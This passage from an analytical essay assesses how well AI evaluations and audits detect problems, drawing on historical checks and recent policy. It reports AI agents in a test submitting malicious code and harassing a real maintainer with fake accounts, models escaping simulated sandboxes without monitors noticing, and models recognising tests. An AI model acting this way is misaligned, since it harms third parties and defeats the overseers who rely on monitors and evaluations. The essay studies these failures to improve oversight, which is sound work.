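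Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to register their audits with the enforcing agency before using a tool, keep old audits available, and calculate how much missing data could change the results. Registration would help most with null compliance, but only if the law also stopped employers from declaring themselves exempt. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would cover some harmless software and cost employers more, but a regulator could determine whether the law applies to a tool by examining the software.

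Connecticut's new AI law, the first to build on New York's experience with Local Law 144, takes effect for hiring tools in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, it requires employers to tell people about the tools but, unlike New York's law, does not require bias audits. It lets courts consider an employer's own tests for bias when someone sues for discrimination. Employers will have a reason to test their tools and show a court the favorable results, and they will again decide what to test and which data to use.

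## What evaluations of frontier AI models can detect

The auditors in Gujarat had instruments that worked. It is less clear that evaluations work for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. They have found serious problems in frontier models, so they are already more useful than polygraph screening for spies. But an evaluation that finds no problems is often weak evidence that the model is safe.

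### Capability, behavior and safety cases

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. It is valid if the tasks require that ability and the model did not see the answers in training. Testers who want to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous must also show that poor tools or instructions did not cause its failures.

A behavior test measures what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies to finish a task. It is valid if the model behaves the same way in real use, but even then it can miss rare behavior. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Finding no harmful behavior in 1,000 conversations is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 incidents per million conversations.

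A safety case is a developer's argument, based on test results and safeguards, that the risk from a model is acceptably low. An outside review of a safety case is useful only if the reviewer would notice a false premise or a conclusion that the premises don't support.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare an audit to a statistical test, which starts from a presumption and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. When the results are inconclusive, a model passes only if the auditor presumed it was safe. Cen and Alur also point out that an auditor who can only query a model cannot tell whether the developer follows good practices. A safety case review can cover those practices, but it depends on documents the developer supplies.

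The auditor also needs a standard to test against. Auditors of hiring tools in New York could at least compare their ratios with the four-fifths rule. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, observe that AI safety has no comparable definition and that much of the research assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

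Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear or agreed definition. Others borrowed convenient questions from existing exams. An exam that students take without a calculator uses easy numbers, so a good score does not show how well a model performs on harder ones.

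Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. If one model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly and another answers 164, the second scores two percentage points higher, but chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

These are faults in how researchers design benchmarks and report results. A badly defined benchmark may still predict how well a model does in practice. Most benchmarks with these faults have not been tested for this, so they have not been shown to fail.

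A model may also have seen a test's answers during training. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that about 34 percent of the tasks in the collection METR drew on had public solutions, which were almost certainly in the models' training data. It was unclear how many of those tasks METR had used. One of the main researchers behind the time-horizon measurements also wrote that people overstate their precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support (METR, 2026).

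METR has since added new and harder tasks, but models are catching up with those too. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model it had tested had solved, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic, because the tests alone could not support it.

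Success on a hard new task is good evidence that a model has an ability. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, and it gets harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. Test writers have to keep up with that pace to be able to show what a model cannot do.

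### Safetywashing

A safety benchmark can measure a real property other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's scores on standard capability benchmarks into a single number, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores correlated with that number across dozens of models.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely follow models' general capabilities. One popular benchmark of truthfulness, for example, asks about common misconceptions, so a model that knows more will score higher without being any more honest. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The developer might do this sincerely, since anyone who trusts the name of the benchmark could make the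 same mistake.

A score that correlates strongly with general capability still has some value, because users benefit from a model that repeats fewer misconceptions. But it cannot show whether the developer's safety work achieved anything. This criticism does not apply to every benchmark, since some, including several on social bias, did not track general capability closely.

Choosing benchmarks that are independent of capability would solve only part of the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on benchmarks of alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. If it has, a score can rise without either capability or safety improving. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine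 human control, and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" suggests the science is more advanced than it is.

### What testers have found

In July 2026, while testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could hack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that in a small number of runs AI agents took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and had turned off the usual cyber safeguards. AISI says that no harm resulted.

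AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how its researchers replayed the scenario. When they told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. But when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A test that only asked the model about its values could therefore have wrongly suggested that it would not attack. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

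By the start of October, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It then resumed most of its testing.

This is strong evidence that an evaluation can expose dangerous behavior, because the testers watched the model do it and could repeat the experiment. But AISI was measuring hacking skill and found the misconduct by accident. It happened in only a few runs, so a shorter test might have missed it. The realistic conditions that exposed the behavior also put outsiders at risk, so testers cannot simply make every test as realistic as possible.

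Other testers have found problems by deliberately looking for them. In 2025, AISI's staff found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, although the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. In February and March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them (METR, 2026).

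Red-team exercises resemble the covert tests at airports. A single working attack proves that a weakness exists, even if people disagree about how to define safety. If the attackers find nothing, how much that shows depends on how skilled they were and how long they tried.

### Models that recognize tests

In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. We cannot tell from the attack rate alone whether they became safer or better at distinguishing a test from real work.

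Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, the testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 2 percent. If its successor recognizes 95 percent, they will measure 0.5 percent and may report a large improvement, although the successor behaves no better in actual use. Covert tests of airport screeners would fail in the same way if the screeners recognized the testers.

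A model may behave the same even when its output states that it is being tested, but testers would have to show this. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own risk assessment is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning, partly to find out whether it suspects a test, but this is becoming less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. If a model can do that much thinking without writing it down, its failure to mention a test is weaker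 evidence than it used to be that it doesn't suspect one.

AISI also tested whether a monitor that saw only a model's actions would detect the model escaping from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, which the 45 percent excludes, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

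These results come from tests in which researchers used a version of the model with its safeguards off and instructed it to try to escape, so they don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. They do, however, show that a monitor's record against last year's models is a poor guide to its performance against this year's.

AISI had predicted this kind of decline in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which drew on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that by December some of the properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI researchers similarly concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. The researchers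 acknowledged that their two measures were imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor.

AISI still considers monitoring useful. It publishes unfavorable findings about its own methods, so people who rely on AI monitors have a chance to notice when the monitors stop working. TSA was slow to publish such findings about behavior screening.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one of the most detailed safety cases that any AI company has made public. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely for several reasons:

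- The models probably do not have strong abilities to do harm covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects everything a model does, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did try to cause harm.

Part of the evidence for the third claim comes from training processes that Anthropic designed adversarially, to create a bad model and check whether the tests expose it. This is the closest equivalent to hiding a fake bomb in a suitcase to test airport screeners. Although it is the most direct kind of evidence, Anthropic says only that this experience makes severe hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

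In October, three METR researchers published an outside assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

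That last doubt is about the report's detection rate. A method that would probably give the same answer whether the risk is high or low adds little to what people already believed. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and the methods would give a verdict of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high. A verdict of "low" would then reduce the 10 percent only to about 8.6 percent.

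An argument that relies on models' limited capabilities also gets weaker with each new model. Mythos 5 was one of the main models in the report, and in June METR had already been unable to set an upper limit on that model's abilities with its hardest software tasks.

#### Why the review was more than a ceremony

The METR researchers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but publicly rejected much of the reasoning behind it, unlike the accommodating inspectors whom Meyer and Rowan described. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have given alignment training and safeguards more of the credit.

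The researchers also read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples the company left out of the public one. These examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not see the examples but did learn that they lowered the researchers' opinion of the monitoring. Job applicants in New York do not learn even whether the findings of an unpublished audit were favorable.

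METR has disagreed with Anthropic on other points too, which suggests that Anthropic did not choose it only for a stamp of approval. In an earlier review, METR found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) then reviewed planned changes and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from that summer's models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

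#### Where its limits lay

The October reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether the argument held together, but without anything like the back-checks in Gujarat, they could not check whether the company had described its own tests and monitoring correctly.

Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the authors say that they changed none of their conclusions. The right still matters because the public may never hear about a review that a company vetoes. The publication of a critical review suggests that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

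Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center with some of those employees.

The point about authority is correct, since METR can publish its opinion but cannot stop a release. The point about independence fits METR less well. According to METR (2026), it was not paid to assess Claude Mythos 5.1, so it had no fee to lose, unlike the auditors in Gujarat. But it depended on Anthropic for most of its evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A reviewer that needs a company's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even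 if the company isn't paying.

Some of these terms have since changed. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team has, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

Giving auditors more access has not made all their evidence public. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations,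 so an auditor with excellent access can still be unsure what the results mean.

### Validated, untested and misleading evaluations

The same evaluation can be reliable when it finds a problem but unreliable when it finds none, so the table classifies evaluations by the conclusion that people draw from them.

| Conclusion drawn from the evaluation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model has an ability, because it completed new, realistic tasks | Validated | The testers saw it succeed, and it could not have memorized the answers |
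| A safeguard or monitor has a weakness, because testers got past it | Validated | One repeatable attack is enough |
| A model can behave dangerously, because it did so in a realistic test | Validated | Testers can replay the scenario, though the rate in ordinary use remains unknown |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability, because it failed some tasks | Untested in most cases | Better tools or instructions might change the result, and the hardest tasks no longer set an upper limit for some models |
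| A model is well behaved, because it did nothing wrong in tests | Untested | Testers do not know how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real |
| The risk is low, because an outside reviewer accepted the safety case | Untested | Reviewers have found flaws, but nobody knows how many they miss |
| A model is safer, because it scored higher on a benchmark that tracks general capability | Known to mislead | The score would rise without any work on safety |
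| A monitor will catch a new model, because it caught older ones | Known to mislead | AISI found that recent models got past the same kind of monitor much more often |

Most of the untested conclusions are ones a company would like to draw before releasing a model. They could still be right, whereas the poor results of a polygraph screening program are already known. Testing these conclusions means giving evaluators models and safety cases with known faults, without telling them where the faults are, and counting how many they find.

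## What the cases predict for AI audits

An auditor who agrees to search for planted faults may miss most of them, which would embarrass both the auditor and the client. The TSA and the agencies that use polygraphs went for years without good figures on what they missed. AI audits could likewise become routine long before anyone knows how much they catch.

The argument for expecting this is an analogy with the earlier cases:

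1. Demand for checks grows when organizations are under pressure to show that they are acting, whether or not the checks can detect much.
2. When an AI audit misses a problem, people find out late or not at all.
3. AI developers choose their auditors, pay them and control what they can see.
4. The rules reward a developer for having an audit, whatever the auditor finds.

If this argument is right, AI audits will spread faster than evidence that they work. The audits might still work, since the argument is only about how soon anyone will know. The argument would be much weaker if audit failures were easy to see or if auditors did not depend on developers, because either would help produce that evidence.

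### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted for their frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems.
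- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The two-page text had no deadlines, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

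| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

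Auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet its own deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor could report in March 2027 or two years later. Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may take the job without knowing exactly what those standards will require.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a company that assesses cybersecurity and AI systems, objects in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (2026) that the accord does not specify who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to test only some of them and then issue a favorable report, which customers might take as approval of the whole system.

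Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another auditing company, made a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He wants rules partly so that careful auditors do not lose business to careless ones.

Both companies sell audits, and strict entry rules would probably help established firms like these. But Sullivan's worry about price is reasonable, because clients who cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one, or do not mind which they get, will tend to choose the cheaper one. Desai's proposals, which include minimum qualifications and outside review of auditors' work, would help with this. A highly qualified auditor could still miss most of what matters, as a qualified polygraph examiner can.

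### What the law requires

Most frontier AI laws rely on developers to assess themselves. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the laws of California and New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Neither California's law, which took effect in January 2026, nor New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, requires an outside audit.

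The EU's AI Act also lets the makers of some high-risk systems assess their own compliance, as Burnat and Davidson point out. But it gives the AI Office the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require changes. Such an evaluation would not depend on an auditor hired by the model's maker.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law requiring outside audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Annual audits begin in 2028. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These thresholds leave companies less room to declare themselves exempt than New York City's hiring law does.

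The auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on managing catastrophic risk. These rules require the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how the developer will recognize dangerous capabilities and respond to them. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls.

Congress has considered going further, but none of the federal proposals is law. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and supervise the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Developers would still hire the auditors. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called another bill, the FRONTIER Act, a meaningful step, but argued in August that oversight would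 begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen.

### Where the demand comes from

The accord followed embarrassing disclosures by several AI companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents, according to Mascellino. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the White House, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the new audits and controls and stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

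Auditors' ability to detect problems has not clearly kept up with this demand. Two weeks before the signing, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described growing calls for independent assessment and called it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A newspaper column republished in Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complained that Illinois had required an audit by a profession that does not exist.

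But these facts also fit a more favorable explanation. Models have broken into outside systems, so it makes sense to want an outsider to examine the controls, and the accord specifically mentions hacking. Illinois delayed its audits until 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare. Lawmakers in California and New York also wanted to show action on these risks but chose disclosure without audits, so pressure does not always lead to audits.

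Neither the accord nor the Illinois law requires anyone to measure how many known faults an auditor finds, which is better evidence for the first premise. Illinois does require auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and access to technical experts, but a buyer who cared mainly about detection would also want to know the detection rate.

### How soon failures come to light

The AI incidents of 2026 count against the second premise. The public learned within months that AI models had attacked real systems, whereas covert tests at airports stayed secret for years. The UK's AI Security Institute also published its own mistakes.

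These were failures of models and test environments, however. An incident is evidence of a failed audit only if an auditor had already approved the controls that failed, and the accord's auditors have not reported on anything yet. The developers and government testers who could see the incidents disclosed them, but nobody knows how many others they overlooked.

Illinois will require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but its definition is narrow. In the version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers four kinds of incident:

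- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

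If a model broke into a company's computers during a test without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the incident would probably not have to be reported to Illinois. Most of the incidents that made 2026 look so transparent could therefore happen again without a report to the state.

The public will also see little of what developers do report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the state will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting by January 1, 2029. Readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which developers had them, so they cannot check whether an auditor had recently approved the controls involved.

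A yearly audit can also be out of date when it appears, because models improve quickly. If an auditor examines a developer's controls in January, a report published in December might describe protection against models much weaker than the developer's current ones.

The second premise is therefore only partly true. People are likely to hear about dramatic failures, particularly while developers choose to disclose them, but will find it much harder to connect a failure to the audit that should have prevented it.

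### Who chooses, pays and gives access

The third premise is largely true of the accord, because companies hire their own auditors and the accord does not limit their choice by defining independence. Illinois has better rules. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published.

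But the developer still chooses an auditor each year. An auditor who reports serious violations could lose the next contract even if no payment depends on the result. The experiment in Gujarat dealt with this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund, and Illinois does neither.

The developer can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These restrictions are reasonable for a company protecting its model from theft, but they could make it hard for a second auditor to repeat the work. The researchers in Gujarat caught false readings through such repeat checks.

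After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send the redacted report to the state. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper found no provision giving the state an explicit right to see the full report, so state officials might be unable to check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a serious failure.

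Some outside evaluations avoid these problems. The EU's AI Office can act on its own authority, and METR took no payment for reviewing one of Anthropic's models, though it still depended on the company for access.

### Passing an audit and doing well

A developer that skips its Illinois audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, as Levi and colleagues explain. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Developers probably have a stronger incentive to avoid being blamed for having no audit if a disaster happens.

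The fourth premise is too strong for the Illinois law, because results matter there too. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks, and auditors have to report material violations. But each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A developer could set a threshold too high, follow its framework perfectly and get an excellent report.

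A weak standard can have the same effect as a weak framework. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) examines how crime laboratories test software that analyzes DNA. Samples from crime scenes often contain DNA from several people. The software compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, that the suspect contributed to the sample and that the suspect did not. By March 2025, laboratories had used one such program, STRmix, in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

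The software is less reliable for some samples, such as those with many contributors or very little DNA. Each laboratory therefore has to test which samples the software handles acceptably before using it in cases. In two federal cases, *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, courts excluded the software's results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratories had tested.

A standard for these tests, ASB 018, appeared in 2020. Jin and colleagues treated the laboratories' tests as audits and examined five published reports on them. All five could be read as complying with the standard, but all fell short of its aims, from the choice of what to test to how the laboratories reported the results.

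For example, the standard was supposed to make laboratories restrict their use of the software wherever it had failed. The reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. They also left out details that an outsider would need to verify the results. Part of the problem was that the standard told laboratories to "address" or "consider" some issues, which they could do with little or no testing.

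Compliance with standards can still help persuade a court. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated a program's compliance with the relevant standards, including those of the body behind ASB 018, as a reason to admit its results.

Five reports are too few to show how common these problems are, and the study did not measure whether the software gave wrong answers. The laboratories were testing software they wanted to use, so an independent auditor might do better. But if the standard is vague, even a good auditor could produce a report that meets it and reveals little.

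Illinois requires AI audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but for frontier models these are still at an early stage. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. They know the technology best, but they would also find it much easier to meet a duty to "consider" a risk than a duty to catch a given share of planted faults.

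### Why a seller stops at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson's proxy compliance model shows how a company can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm, even if nobody lies. In the model, a vendor sells an AI system, a deployer buys and uses it, and a regulator, which makes no choices, applies fixed penalties when there is evidence of harm.

The vendor moves first, choosing auditability, *t*, and mitigation, *e*. Auditability is how open the system is to inspection, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mitigation is how much the vendor reduces the chance of harm. The deployer sees both, buys the system only if *t* reaches a required minimum, and then decides how much monitoring, *m*, to do.

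In the worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 − *e* and the required minimum for *t* is 0.2. The chance that usable evidence turns up is *p* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*), so both openness and monitoring make evidence more likely. With the penalty set to 1, the vendor's costs are:

cost = t²/2 + e²/2 + (0.6 − e)(p + A)

*A* is the additional exposure to penalties that independent audits create. The squared terms mean that each improvement costs more than the one before.

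The vendor chooses *t* = 0.2 because the deployer already accepts that level. Raising it to 0.3 would cost more and give the regulator better evidence without winning another sale. If there were no monitoring, this increase would raise the chance of usable evidence from 18 to 26 percent.

The deployer monitors only if it can use the evidence, for example to demand compensation or threaten to leave. The model divides the value of this recourse by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the cost of switching to another vendor. The deployer keeps half of that value at a switching cost of 1, but only a tenth at a switching cost of 9, so it then hardly monitors.

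The vendor then reduces harm until the next improvement would cost more than it would save in expected penalties. Part of the saving is indirect, because a safer system gives the deployer less reason to monitor. The table shows the results.

| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audits (*A*) | Auditability | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer locked in, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
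| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and strong independent audits | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 |

Expected harm falls from 0.37 to 0 across the rows, although auditability is the same in each. In this example, independent audits that raised *A* to about 0.42 would eliminate the harm, however expensive switching was. With *A* at 0.2 and the deployer still locked in, expected harm would be about 0.19.

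Burnat and Davidson did not calibrate the example to real data. The model also has only one vendor and one round, so it leaves out competition and reputation. Its main use is to show that an audit changes the vendor's behavior only if it makes penalties more likely. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that outside audits can themselves become a form of proxy compliance. An audit done for show would have an *A* close to zero, and the first row of the table would again apply to a locked-in deployer.

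### Checks that work

A fair objection to comparing AI audits with polygraphs, behavior screening and fake bomb detectors is that these checks are well known because they failed. We can't estimate how often safety checks fail by looking only at notorious failures.

Workplace inspections in California are a good counterexample. The state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, so David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson could compare them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In a 2012 study in *Science*, they found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

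Unlike most AI audits, these inspections were done by government inspectors whom employers did not choose or pay, and the state could impose fines. An unguarded machine is also easier to recognize than a deceptive model. The study therefore shows that a compulsory check can work well, but its result may not extend to checks that the developer controls.

The safety certificates discussed earlier fit the analogy less well. Companies chose to be certified and paid for it, yet US workplaces still seemed to have fewer injuries afterward. A check can evidently work even when the company has control over the auditor. That control may do less damage when the company has its own reasons to want the improvement, as employers do with injuries, which cost them money.

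### Developers want to know too

AI developers may have a similar reason to want good audits. If a model attacks a stranger's computer, its developer can lose customers and face lawsuits. Developers also need to know what their models can do in order to sell them.

In the model's worked example, the vendor cares about harm only because of the penalties. If it also lost business worth about 42 percent of the full penalty with each harmful event, it would eliminate the harm without any independent audit. A developer that already bears much of the damage from its mistakes therefore needs less outside pressure.

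This objection is strong where faults are common and customers notice them. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and the damage to everyone else could be far greater. A developer can also learn what it needs from private tests, which might produce excellent internal evidence without giving the public any way to judge the auditor.

Competition could push developers toward demanding audits or easy ones. A developer with a good record might publish a demanding audit to win customers, and its rivals might have to do the same. But if customers cannot tell demanding audits from easy ones, the developer would pay more for no advantage.

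### Predictions

The argument is more useful if later events can prove it wrong. The table gives predictions for the accord and the Illinois law.

| By | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2027 | At least five of the accord's six signatories will have announced that they hired an external auditor | Two or more have not |
| March 31, 2027 | No signatory will have published standards that state what share of planted faults its controls must catch | One publishes such a figure |
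| December 31, 2027 | Fewer than three signatories will have published a full report by the auditor they hired, apart from redactions for security | Three or more have |
| December 31, 2027 | No auditor hired under the accord will have published its detection rate from a blind trial with planted faults | One publishes such a rate |
| March 31, 2029 | The state's first yearly report will list fewer than five critical safety incidents | It lists five or more |
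| March 31, 2029 | At least four-fifths of the first audit reports published under the Illinois law will find substantial compliance | More than a fifth find otherwise |

Some of these predictions would also come true if audits worked well. Companies might hire auditors on time because they want to find problems, and the first Illinois reports might be favorable because developers had followed the law. Incidents could be rare because the models were safe.

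The prediction about blind trials is the most informative. If an auditor published its detection rate by the end of 2027, clients and regulators would have evidence about that auditor within a year of the deadline for hiring one. This would count against the argument even if the rate were very low, because they would then know to avoid that auditor.

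## How organizations drop or repair failing checks

A published detection rate helps only if somebody acts on it. Lawmakers have banned a failing check, a standards body has withdrawn its advice, and hospitals have found ways to break bad habits.

### A ban: the Employee Polygraph Protection Act

In the late 1980s, people in the United States took more than two million polygraph tests a year, mostly for private employers. *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987*, a 1988 report by the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources, cited data suggesting that 70 percent of the tests were given to job applicants and 15 percent were random tests of staff. The other 15 percent were about a specific incident, the only use for which the committee found some evidence of validity.

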